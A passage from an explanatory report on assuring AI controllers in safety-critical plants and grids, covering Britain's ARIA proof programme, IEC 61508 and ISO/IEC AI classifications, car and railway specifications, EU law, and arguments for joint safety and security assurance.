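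This answers the objection for quantities that engineers know to be uncertain. It doesn't help with anything missing from the model, such as the unreacted chemicals that build up when the tank is too cold. The specification can also be wrong. The computer in the English reactor accident was supposed to hold its outputs constant during an alarm, and a proof would have confirmed that it did.

Margins also reduce the benefit of using AI. Dalrymple's grid controller would save money partly by running with less spare capacity, but that capacity protects the grid against surprises that no model includes. Before giving it up, a grid operator would need evidence that the model is accurate close to the limits, where there is usually the least data. Proof therefore shifts much of the testing from the controller to the model. This still helps, because the company can keep using the same plant model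 when it retrains the network, and the proof for the new network can be largely automatic.

### What the British programme has produced

Dalrymple's ideas became a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would work on quantitative safety guarantees for AI (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

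One of the Oxford projects, SAGEflex, aims to coordinate devices such as electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on power grids, and to prepare its software for ARIA's method of checking AI (PSAL Oxford, *ARIA SAGEflex*). One of its main results so far comes from *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026), which simulated 1,000 batteries, heat pumps and generators on a standard test network. Each device had its own small neural network and used only local information. During training, the method penalised the networks for pushing the grid's voltage outside its limits.

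On one test day, networks trained without this penalty exceeded the voltage limit by up to 3.6% of the nominal voltage. The penalty reduced the excess to just under 1%, while costs rose by 6%. Training took only 15 minutes on one workstation, so the method looks practical. But the voltage still exceeded the limit, and Zhou and colleagues don't prove how far over it could go on another day.

ARIA has since moved away from physical systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so it made less sense to pay a team to develop specialised ones. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to software tools for writing and checking proofs. It also cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications but let the first-round projects finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme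 is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million.

Ammann, the programme's new director, is more cautious about grids than Dalrymple was in 2025. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, she writes that finding a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. She suggests training a second network to act as a certificate, much like the Lyapunov function for the reactor, and having a simpler program check it. Energy and industrial control remain on her list of later applications, but because of the change of course, the programme may end in 2027 without showing that its guarantees work on a real grid or plant.

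### Can AI make software proofs cheaper?

Proofs about conventional software have a longer record. Ammann cites an American military programme in which formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. The obstacle was the effort required, since verifying seL4 alone took about 20 person-years.

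AI may reduce the effort needed to prove software correct. That effort has tended to grow too fast with the size of the system, and Ammann expects AI tools to change this. ARIA is funding its eight cybersecurity projects to find out whether AI can help to prove widely used software and hardware secure, including code on millions of Android devices. The work these proofs take can be compared fairly with the work seL4 took only if they cover as much, because proving a narrow property, such as the absence of memory errors, takes less work than proving that a program does everything it should.

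AI can already write verification tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University took two months to build the tool that came second in the neural-network competition, mostly using Claude. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

For the reactor, proof may be most useful in the conventional parts around the AI. When the AI also provided the operator's warnings, 99% confidence that the trip's program was perfect gave an upper limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵ runaways per year from program faults. If a proof raised that confidence to 99.9%, the limit would fall to 5 × 10⁻⁶, still above the target of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Also adding a separate alarm would lower it to 5 × 10⁻⁷.

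To justify that much confidence, a proof would have to show that the program closes the feed valve whenever the measured temperature passes 160 °C. A proof that the program never crashes would not be enough, because a program can run without crashing and still close the valve too late. Even the stronger proof would not show that 160 °C is low enough, that the sensor reads correctly, or that a valve unused for a year will move.

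## What do current standards and regulators require?

A company that has tested its learned controller, put safeguards around it and perhaps proved some of its properties still has to persuade an assessor and a regulator that it is safe. Both usually start from published standards. A company can hardly ignore a standard that its regulator uses as a benchmark, as HSE uses IEC 61508, even though the standard isn't law. The standards now in force contain few requirements specific to learned components, and the documents that would fill this gap are mostly guidance or drafts.

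### IEC 61508 today

The current edition dates from 2010 and hardly deals with AI. Its software part contains tables that grade development techniques for each SIL, and only one row concerns AI. According to *AI at work* (2021), that row covers the use of AI to correct errors, and the grade at SIL 1 is neutral. From SIL 2 upwards the grade is "not recommended". The reason, according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, is that AI may make it harder to show that software is correct, simple, predictable and testable.

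This is weaker than a ban, because a company may use a technique that the standard does not recommend if it records its reasons and the assessor agrees. The row also concerns AI that repairs errors, which is a different task from deciding when to shut down a reactor. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* nevertheless treats the row as a judgment on AI in general. An assessor might well do the same, because it would also be hard to make a neural network meet the standard's other software rules.

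The reactor originally needed a SIL 1 trip, and at that level the standard neither recommends AI nor advises against it. When an AI controller also provided the operator's warnings, the trip had to reach SIL 3, where the standard advises against AI. But the standard's row on AI applies only to safety functions. A company can install a learned controller today without violating it, as long as the company recalculates the SIL the trip needs and doesn't rely on the controller for safety.

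Standards derived from IEC 61508 for railways, process plants and machinery are just as rigid, according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*. In 2022, the paper identified only one safety standard that left room for AI, the car industry's ISO 26262, and only because it didn't mention AI.

### The next edition

A third edition of IEC 61508 is close to completion. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, an entry in a commercial catalogue of standards, lists a clarification of "artificial intelligence" among the main changes. BSI, Britain's national standards body, has published the draft wording. The new edition would apply to two classes of algorithm. Engineers can develop and review Class I algorithms with existing safety standards. Class II algorithms need more than those standards, so a company would also have to meet the requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440.

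Voting on Parts 2 and 7 of the new edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3* and *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, which still list both parts as in development. Part 3, which covers software, is the most relevant to AI. Consultation on its European draft ended in May 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN IEC 61508-3:2025* (2025). Assessors continue to use the 2010 edition until the new one appears.

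Some other changes are also relevant to learned components. Part 2 gains requirements on common-cause failures, and Part 7 gains explanations and examples of "proven in use", the argument that a part is safe because it has worked well for a long time. A supplier with a record like ENEOS's might want to make that argument. The series will still require engineers to consider deliberate attacks when they analyse hazards and risks, but the requirements for preventing attacks will remain in separate security standards.

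### How ISO/IEC classify AI

The classes come from TR 5469, the technical report from 2024 that has already supplied many of the definitions used here. ISO/IEC sort each use of AI in two ways, by what the AI does and by how well engineers can assess it. The first gives a usage level. Levels C and D have come up before, but there are six in all:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the reactor |
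|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | A network that triggers the trip |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A network that checks the trip's sensor for faults |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model that writes the trip's program |
| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A language model that writes the program for a display |
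| C | Has no part in the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller that changes how often the trip must act |
| D | Has no part in the safety function and cannot affect it | A model that forecasts energy bills from copied data |

The other axis is the technology class. It includes classes I and II, which the draft of IEC 61508 also uses, and class III, for which no known set of methods is sufficient.

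One system can contain technology from several classes. The software libraries that do a network's multiplications are ordinary programs, so ISO/IEC put them in class I. The trained network that runs on them is more likely to be in class II or III. An assessor can therefore check much of the software in the usual way and concentrate on the trained network.

The usage level and the class together give a recommendation:

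| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing safety standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known in January 2024 |
| D | Existing safety standards | Existing safety standards | Existing safety standards |

At levels A1 to C, all learning must take place before the system goes into use, and only AI at level D may keep learning in operation. This would exclude a reactor controller like the one in the Simplex variant that retrains its network while the plant runs.

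### Applying the scheme to the reactor

Suppose the learned controller is a small network with a few temperature inputs, and engineers can prove a minimum valve opening for it. It would probably be in class II, and at level C the company would know roughly what to do. If the network were too large for such a proof, the controller might be in class III. ISO/IEC would then have no method to recommend, even though the trip is conventional and shares nothing with the controller.

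This conflicts with the advice to treat AI as an untrusted black box and rely on the safeguards around it. The table looks too strict here, since a better trip and a separate alarm can make up for a poor controller. But the calculation behind that conclusion assumed at most 0.5 dangerous controller failures a year, and the company would need some evidence about the network to justify even that figure.

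The boundary between the classes is also unclear. A component belongs in class II if someone can identify adequate methods for it, so two assessors who disagree about the methods will also disagree about the class. The table does not distinguish between SILs either. A learned trip in class II gets the same entry whether it has to work nine times out of ten or 9,999 times out of 10,000, so any difference in treatment has to come from the additional requirements. ISO/IEC present the scheme only as an example of how to classify AI.

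Level D avoids these problems, so companies have a reason to claim it. Yet the leak-forecasting model in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, which is at level D, uses the same sensor readings as the emergency shutdown. If a sensor read too low, the shutdown might not activate, and the operators' forecast would also be falsely reassuring. The model would not have caused the shutdown to fail, so level D may be formally correct, but the operators would not be an independent safeguard.

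### Three stages of evidence

For technology that existing standards don't fully cover, ISO/IEC propose a "three-stage realization principle". It divides an AI system into acquiring data, extracting knowledge from the data and from human experts, and processing new inputs to produce outputs. At each stage, the developer chooses the properties the system should have, selects methods for achieving or checking them, and sets criteria for accepting the results. For the learned reactor controller, this might give:

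| Stage | Desired property | Method | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | The data cover restarts as well as normal running | Count the restarts in the plant records | At least 300 complete restarts |
| Knowledge induction | The network never cools too little when the tank is hot | Mathematical proof | Valve opening of at least 0.4 from 140 to 150 °C |
| Processing and output | The controller loses control before the tank gets too hot | Simplex monitor with its own sensor | Handover by 138 °C |

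The developer must then argue that meeting all these criteria makes the risk tolerable by an ordinary test such as ALARP. ISO/IEC suggest presenting the argument in an assurance case. This is a sensible way to organise the evidence, but the developer sets the numbers in the last column, so someone still has to explain why 300 restarts are enough and not 3,000.

TR 5469 is guidance, so no company has to follow it. Its methods also cover only protective functions. ISO/IEC offer no method for AI that helps design out a hazard, for example by proposing a more dilute mixture for the reactor.

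### The successor to TR 5469

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn the guidance into requirements. It will have three parts:

- Part 1 contains the requirements. ISO listed it in June 2026 as a committee draft, a version on which the committee's members comment before a final vote.
- Part 2 gives guidance on them. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes its scope but gives no dates.
- Part 3 gives examples of application. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, a listing from Serbia's standards institute.

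The hydrogen paper, from October 2026, still cites the series as a committee draft.

According to ISO/IEC's summary, Part 1 would set requirements for the properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures of AI in the three roles that TR 5469 describes. It would therefore cover the reactor's learned controller, even though the reactor's trip is conventional. Part 1 would supplement existing safety standards. BSI add that the series will consider how security threats can affect safety. The summary doesn't specify how much evidence a class II component will need, which is what companies most want to know.

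If the new edition of IEC 61508 comes out first, it will refer a company with a class II trip to a document that is not yet finished.

### How cars divide the work

The car industry already has a published specification for AI. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is designed for use with ISO 26262. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system built around it, while ISO 26262 covers the vehicle function as a whole and every part that isn't a trained model, including conventional code that prepares the model's inputs.

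They apply this to a network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. A simple non-AI monitor reads the battery's voltage and temperature and can block the network's output. ISO 26262 is enough for the monitor.

Skoglund and colleagues point out that the monitor can take full responsibility for safety only if it can intervene in every type of network failure. Their monitor covers some failures. The network and the checks around it still have to handle the others, such as an estimate stuck at a plausible value, so they also need evidence under ISO/PAS 8800. An assessor could also ask which failures the reactor's Simplex monitor covers, since it would not detect unreacted chemicals building up in a cold tank.

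According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI and link each one to requirements on the training data, in both directions. They must test the AI alone and in the vehicle, and monitor it in use. If they modify the AI, including by retraining it, it must be approved again before release.

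Abbaspour and colleagues also give illustrative requirements for a network that decides whether a car is on a motorway, where the driver may let go of the wheel. The network must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours, which at 100 km/h is one per 1,000 km. Their example target for the whole system is one undesired event per million kilometres, so a network that just met its requirement would still need other safeguards in the car to catch 999 of every 1,000 errors.

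The same example shows a weakness in ISO 26262. An ordinary analysis gives this network no safety rating because the driver remains responsible for the car, but a driver who is wrongly offered hands-off driving on a road beside the motorway may accept. Advisory tools in industrial plants could escape scrutiny for the same reason.

### Railways keep AI out of safety functions

Railways apply a different limit, using AI only where safety does not depend on it, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who work for the train maker Alstom. Systems that keep trains apart or limit their speed often have to meet SIL 4, which means fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. AI models typically aim for an accuracy of 80–99%. These figures measure different things, but a rough comparison is possible. A network that checks the track for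 obstacles once a second with 99% accuracy makes about 36 errors an hour. Most would be harmless, but even if only one in a million were dangerous, the rate of dangerous failures would be thousands of times above the SIL 4 limit.

A German specification from 2025, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, addresses part of the problem by setting out how to define and maintain an operating domain for AI on railways. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues illustrate this with a network that inspects photographs of welds. Experts set limits on the photographs' brightness, rotation (up to 30° either way) and shift (up to 5 millimetres), and software can then check whether each new photograph falls within them. If conditions change and the network needs retraining, engineers also have to revise the domain, which is slow and expensive.

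For safety-related decisions, they consider models simple enough to understand, such as small decision trees, to be the only safe way to get trustworthy explanations at present. Relying on such models gives up much of what makes neural networks attractive. They also find that existing laws and standards, even together, don't provide clear guidelines for AI in safety-critical railway systems.

### Advice from the security agencies

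In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published voluntary principles that apply across infrastructure. The agencies acknowledge that current international technical standards for AI are broadly written for office IT. The AI standards they recommend consulting all concern cybersecurity, so they would help a company protect its reactor controller from tampering but not calculate a probability of failure on demand (PFD).

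Their most practical advice is about what to do when AI fails. Operators should set thresholds for returning the plant to a non-AI system, such as a minimum level of AI performance. They should also update their safety and emergency procedures to cover the new ways the plant can fail and include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI.

For the reactor, one new failure state would be a broken connection between the AI and the cooling valve. If the valve stayed in its last position and the connection broke just after catalyst entered the tank, this could repeat the English accident. A HAZOP of the original plant would not have covered this case, because that plant had no such connection. The company could require the PID rule to take over if no new command arrives within, say, 20 seconds. The agencies leave such numbers to the operator.

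They also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. ENEOS's controller would not satisfy a strict reading of this advice, since it moves the valves itself and operators only supervise. Other recommendations are easier to adopt. Contracts should oblige suppliers to disclose any AI in their products and specify when the operator can turn it off. Logs should distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines, which would help investigators establish what the AI did, but not necessarily why. The agencies consider it an open question whether current methods of explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial plants.

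### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law. Its strictest duties, short of a ban, apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

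It can be hard to tell what counts as a safety component. The Act's definition, as adopted in 2024, includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. That could cover an autopilot like Swissgrid's if a grid operator in the EU used one. But the Act's introduction describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. On that reading, the rules might not apply to an AI that runs the grid, even though they would apply to one that only watches for faults.

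Chemical plants are not on the EU AI Act's list of infrastructure, but a machine-learning system that shuts down a reactor might still be high-risk as a safety component of pressure equipment, which EU product law regulates. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues expect many railway uses of AI to be high-risk. The Act's detailed duties do not apply directly to AI in rail products, but EU lawmakers must take them into account when they write future railway rules.

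The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to manage its risks, use suitable data, keep logs and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which it does not quantify. People must be able to stop the system safely. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from a company that works on robot certification, distinguishes between taking control away from an AI and physically stopping the machine. This matters for a power grid, where a safe stop requires handing control to something else.

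The Act also requires providers to keep checking that a system complies after sale. Eide and Holt suggest measuring how far the system and its surroundings have moved from their state at certification. They would restrict what the system may do if it has changed, and recertify it for the new conditions if its surroundings have changed. The power-station networks that worked in January and failed by April would probably have needed recertification. Eide and Holt concede that nobody can calculate this distance as a single number, and they have not tested their framework.

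For infrastructure, the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself. This is less demanding than functional safety practice, where an assessor with some independence from the project examines the evidence. The Act is also more lenient than ISO/PAS 8800 about retraining, because planned changes to a learning system do not require a new assessment if the provider described them in the original one.

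### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is stricter about outside assessment. An independent body must assess any safety component, or any system built into a machine, that uses machine learning to perform a safety function and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An example would be a learning system in a robot arm that detects people and stops the arm.

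It isn't clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network whose weights stay fixed after training. If it doesn't, a manufacturer could avoid the outside assessment by freezing the weights. The network would then not change in use, but it would still be hard to find out what it has learned.

The Regulation also covers control systems with self-evolving behaviour. These systems must not make a machine act outside its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. An output limiter or a conventional monitor could help to meet the first requirement, so the Regulation gives manufacturers a reason to build the kind of safeguards that the reactor has.

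### Nuclear power

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* reports that IEC 60880, a standard for software in nuclear power stations, bars AI from high-integrity systems. This is stricter than IEC 61508, which calls AI "not recommended", and leaves a supplier little room to argue for a learned reactor-protection system.

Nuclear regulators have been more open to AI elsewhere in a power station. In September 2024, the British, Canadian and American regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which offers principles but creates no new requirements. The regulators relate the risk of an AI system to its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. A model that recommends when to service a pump would therefore need much less evidence than one that can shut down the reactor. This approach resembles the usage levels of TR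 5469, but it explicitly takes the severity of a failure into account.

### What each document asks for

| Document | Whom it binds | Evidence it asks for | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Companies whose regulator or contract requires it | A calculated failure probability for hardware, and development rules for software | How to assess software that learned its behaviour |
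| IEC 61508, third edition (draft) | Nobody yet | Existing methods for class I, plus TS 22440 for class II | How to assess class III |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Nobody | Properties, methods and acceptance criteria for three stages | The criteria themselves, and how they depend on the SIL |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (draft) | Nobody yet | Prescribed processes, methods and architectures, alongside existing standards | How much evidence a class II component needs |
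| ISO/PAS 8800 | Car makers and suppliers that adopt it | Safety requirements linked to data, tests, monitoring, and new approval after changes | How much of the risk the AI may contribute |
| DIN DKE SPEC 99004 | Railway companies that adopt it | A defined and maintained operating domain | How reliable the AI must be within the domain |
| CISA principles | Nobody | Tests away from the live plant, logs, fallback thresholds and revised emergency procedures | The values of the thresholds |
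| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk AI, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Risk management, suitable data, logs, human oversight and continued checks | What accuracy is "appropriate", and which controllers are safety components |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Makers of machinery for the EU market, from January 2027 | Outside assessment of self-evolving safety components | Whether networks with fixed weights are included |
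| IEC 60880 | Nuclear companies whose regulator requires it | None for AI, which it bars where high integrity is needed | What would justify lifting the bar |

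## What is the case for joint assurance, and what is said against it?

Filling several of these gaps takes two kinds of knowledge. Deciding how much evidence a class II reactor controller needs, for example, requires knowing how quickly the reaction in the tank can run away and how a neural network tends to fail outside its training data, and few people know both. Joint assurance means that plant engineers, AI specialists and security experts search for hazards and weigh the evidence together, or at least in regular contact, instead of each approving a separate part.

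### Farahmand's argument

Farahmand, a researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued for joint assurance in 2023. Teams have traditionally divided a system into parts, checked the safety and security of each part, and combined the results. He thinks this no longer works once a hacker can cause physical harm. At the reactor, a safety engineer and a security engineer might correctly find that the trip is reliable and the office network is well protected, respectively. Neither would necessarily notice a supplier's remote-maintenance link that reaches both the trip and the controller.

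Farahmand says that computer scientists have so far worked mainly with electrical and computer engineers, mostly on smart grids, which leaves transport, machinery and buildings as easy targets. Engineers from different fields already cooperate well, he says, because they share the language of mathematics and aim for "good-enough" safety instead of perfection. Electrical engineers, for instance, helped build the sensors that monitor the Golden Gate Bridge for earthquakes.

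Farahmand and Neu (2025), in *AI Safety for Physical Infrastructures*, suggest that engineers' use of probability could help set the "threshold" and "safety buffer" in computer scientists' models of AI safety. The reactor's Simplex monitor has both, as it takes control from the AI at 138 °C, leaving a buffer of 12 °C below the limit. Suppose tests show that the tank warms by 8 °C on average after a handover, with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. If the rise is normally distributed, it will exceed 12 °C in about 0.4% of handovers. A buffer of 14 °C would reduce this to about one in 30,000. The company could then choose a buffer to suit its target, although the calculated probability depends on the far end of the distribution, as it did for the steel frame.

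Farahmand and Neu expect engineers to benefit too. They propose physics-informed neural networks for research on metal fatigue, where samples are often scarce. These networks learn from data but are also constrained by known physical equations.

They present their paper as the first to show how the two communities can collaborate on AI safety in physical infrastructure. *Safety and Security for Intelligent Infrastructure* (2017) had already made a more general call for engineers and computer scientists to work together, because most security experts aren't trained to build safer devices and many engineers don't automatically consider how a hacker might misuse their designs.

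### What intervening adds to observing

Farahmand also recommends causal models as a common language. He imagines a computer engineer, a mechanical engineer and a security expert investigating an accident in which a driverless car failed to brake for an obstacle. Other cars with the same emergency braking system have had similar accidents. The security expert warns that cyberattacks could have influenced both the braking and the collisions, but has no data on attacks.

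Farahmand gives no figures, so suppose the team has records of 2,000 emergencies:

| | Car reacted late | Car reacted promptly | All emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect brake | 120 collisions in 200 | 160 collisions in 800 | 280 collisions in 1,000 |
| Other brakes | 45 collisions in 100 | 45 collisions in 900 | 90 collisions in 1,000 |

Cars with the suspect brake collided in 28% of emergencies, compared with 9% for other cars. But the manufacturer that fits this brake might also use a poorly protected internet connection, through which attackers interfere with the steering. Its cars would then collide more often even with a different brake.

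The team needs to know how many collisions there would be if every car had the suspect brake, and how many if none did. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, this is P(collision | do(brake)), where "do" means that someone chooses which brake a car has instead of just observing it. An experiment would answer the question, but nobody can ask people to drive in traffic with a suspect brake.

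The team can still calculate the answer from its records under two conditions. The brake must affect collisions only by changing how promptly the car reacts, and the attacks must not affect the reaction in any other way. The first step is to find how dangerous each reaction is, averaged over the two equally large groups of cars:

late reaction: (60% + 45%) ÷ 2 = 52.5% collide

prompt reaction: (20% + 5%) ÷ 2 = 12.5% collide

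The second step is to combine these with how often each type of brake reacts late:

suspect brake in every car: 0.2 × 52.5% + 0.8 × 12.5% = 20.5%

suspect brake in no car: 0.1 × 52.5% + 0.9 × 12.5% = 16.5%

The brake accounts for only 4 points of the 19-percentage-point difference between the two groups. Replacing it would help, but most of the difference would remain until somebody secured the internet connection.

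The weak point is the condition that attacks do not directly influence the emergency brake's reaction. An attacker who tampers with the brake would probably make it react late, and the calculation would then be wrong. Farahmand's diagram has no arrow from the attack to the reaction, but he writes that attacks can affect how the brake functions, so his own example may not meet the condition. Still, drawing the diagram makes such an assumption visible to the whole team. The security expert can object to a missing arrow and the mechanical engineer can check the others, without either having to understand the other's field.

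The same distinction matters for the reactor. In the plant's records, the cooling valve is most open when the tank is hottest, because the PID rule opens it then. A network trained on those records could correctly predict that an open valve goes with a hot tank. A controller that took this to mean that opening the valve heats the tank might close the valve to cool it.

Pearl's framework also covers questions about a single past event, such as whether a particular car would have stopped with a different brake. Accident investigators often ask this kind of question, but answering it usually requires further assumptions about how the car works. Causal models are therefore a promising common language, though Farahmand supports their use with one simplified example and doesn't test whether they help mixed teams reach better conclusions.

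### What two institutions recommend

The National Academies found that machine learning and safety engineering have different methods, standards and cultures, and called for a new engineering discipline that draws on both. To illustrate the gap, they compare an image-recognition algorithm that is right 97% of the time with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ that safety-critical systems commonly have to meet. As with the railway figures, the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one is measured per picture and the other per hour, but the National Academies' conclusion doesn't depend on the exact ratio. They think that machine learning can't close the gap alone, so engineers must design the rest of the system to cope with the algorithm's errors, for instance by adding radar for cases where camera-based recognition fails.

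They recommend that AI researchers develop components that report their uncertainty about each input, recognise inputs unlike their training data, and let people trace errors to their causes. Safety engineers should learn how such components fail and develop ways to catch the failures. Universities should offer graduate courses that combine machine learning with system safety, security and human–machine cooperation.

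The National Academies also want standards bodies to align general AI standards with those of each industry, and an independent body to analyse accidents and near misses. Suppliers would then have to upgrade systems already in use to remove the known causes. The independent body could also report failed trials, which companies rarely publish.

In *The AI Safety Paradox*, Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) reviewed 333 sources for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that supports engineering safety. The paradox is that AI often measurably improves safety but also creates new harms, which may fall on other people. The researchers found that pressure to deploy new technology quickly can displace assurance, and that secrecy about how suppliers build AI is an obstacle to safety. They recommend "end-to-end" assurance, which would cover the data, labour and natural resources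 that go into an AI system as well as its effects long after deployment.

The two reports disagree about what an assessment should cover. The National Academies deliberately limit safety to physical harm, whereas Coldicutt and colleagues include the working conditions of people who label training data and the environmental impact of computing. An assessor of chemical plants is not well qualified to judge these issues, and a safety case that tried to cover everything might never be finished. But the supply chain also directly affects the reactor's safety, because a company that doesn't know where its supplier's model came from can't rule out tampering. The review's two case studies in this area concern driverless cars and financial services, so it offers little detail on how to assure a plant.

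### The same words with different meanings

Even members of a well-chosen team can misunderstand one another. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *An end to end view of AI safety* notes that AI safety has no generally shared definition. In Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety*, the aviation researcher Mykel Kochenderfer explains that aviation safety is physical and means avoiding "metal hitting metal", while other AI systems need a non-physical definition.

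The word "validation" is particularly confusing because safety engineering and machine learning use it differently. Dietterich (2025), a computer scientist, defines it as safety engineers do, as checking that a system's performance meets the needs of its application. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe an earlier step, requirements validation, which checks that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. Engineers have to repeat this step as the design changes, because a safeguard such as a fire-suppression system can bring hazards of its own. In machine learning, validation often means scoring a model on held-back examples to choose between versions.

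Tests can also differ in purpose. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes space projects in which a vibration or vacuum test produces a large set of measurements. Engineers compare these with their model of the equipment to find anything the model left out. A single accuracy score gives them much less to compare.

| Word | Usual meaning in safety engineering | Common meaning in AI | A mistake this could cause |
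|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Freedom from intolerable risk of harm | May also cover bias, misuse or loss of control | A company lets a language model advise operators because it passed "safety tests", which only checked that it refuses harmful requests |
| Risk | Probability of harm combined with its severity | In learning theory, the average error score | An assessor takes a low "risk" to mean few injuries, although the errors all occur during restarts |
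| Robustness | Ability to withstand damage or faults | Steady accuracy when inputs change somewhat | A designer omits a backup sensor because the network is "robust", but nobody tested it with a dead sensor |
| Validation | Checking that the system suits its actual use | Scoring on held-back examples | A manager approves a "validated" controller that nobody has tried on the plant |
| Failure | Loss of a required function, which may be safe or dangerous | Any wrong output | An engineer uses a 1% error rate per decision as if it were a yearly rate of dangerous failures |

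The last of these mistakes would be large. A controller that sets the valve every ten seconds makes over three million decisions a year, so a 1% error rate means about 32,000 errors. Most would probably be harmless, but the error rate alone doesn't show how many are harmful.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), proposes that scientists and engineers use *anquan* only for safety and *anbao* for security. Following Bloomfield and Rushby, Zhao says that safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, while security concerns harm that the surroundings do to the system. The British government treated the two as different in 2025 when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

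Zhao gives the example of a driverless car whose safety case claims that the designers have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker gets past the signature check on software updates and installs an update that changes how the car perceives obstacles. This is a security problem, but it invalidates the safety claim. If the review documents call both kinds of problem *anquan*, reviewers may check that the hazard analysis is complete without asking for evidence about the signature check.

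Zhao wants engineers to keep the concepts apart first and then study how each affects the other, without merging the two fields. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, similarly propose leaving the two kinds of assurance with separate teams that exchange information at agreed points.

The obvious objection is that Chinese laws and standards already use *anquan* for security. Zhao would keep those official names and use *anbao* only in new papers, textbooks and project documents. The car example is hypothetical, and Zhao doesn't show that the shared word has caused a real review to miss a flaw. English has separate words for safety and security, yet Johnson and Kelly describe safety and security staff who often work in separate places. Better vocabulary would make the right question easier to ask, but a review would still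 need someone who understands update signatures.

### Are there really two cultures?

Farahmand's contrast between engineers who accept some risk and computer scientists who want perfection is too simple. In 2023 he applied it to the cybersecurity community. According to Odinokov and Yavorskiy's *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026), his 2025 paper with Neu applies it to computer scientists in general. But much of machine learning is statistical, and researchers who regularly publish systems with, say, 97% accuracy already accept imperfection. The National Academies complain that the statistics behind these systems discount rare events.

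Some computer scientists who favour proof also accept probabilities, as Dalrymple and colleagues do in their guarantees. When Farahmand describes engineers' tolerance for approximate truth, he quotes a 1979 article in a computing journal by the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis.

Engineers have used formal proof for decades. Developers used it on safety software for the driverless line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998. Aircraft software standards have had a supplement on formal methods since 2011. Future of Life Institute's *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* (2018) describes KeYmaera X, a tool that the computer scientist André Platzer and his team built to prove properties of systems that combine software with physical motion.

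Part of the remaining difference comes from the problems each group has to solve. A security expert may be right to reject a small known weakness, even if an engineer would accept a random fault of the same probability, such as a worn relay failing, because an attacker can choose when to exploit the weakness.

The National Academies' version of the gap is more convincing than Farahmand's. AI researchers have mostly studied the average performance of a component by itself, whereas safety engineers care about rare failures of a whole system. This still supports joint work, but suggests that AI researchers mainly need to learn about rare events and physical consequences.

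### Objections and replies

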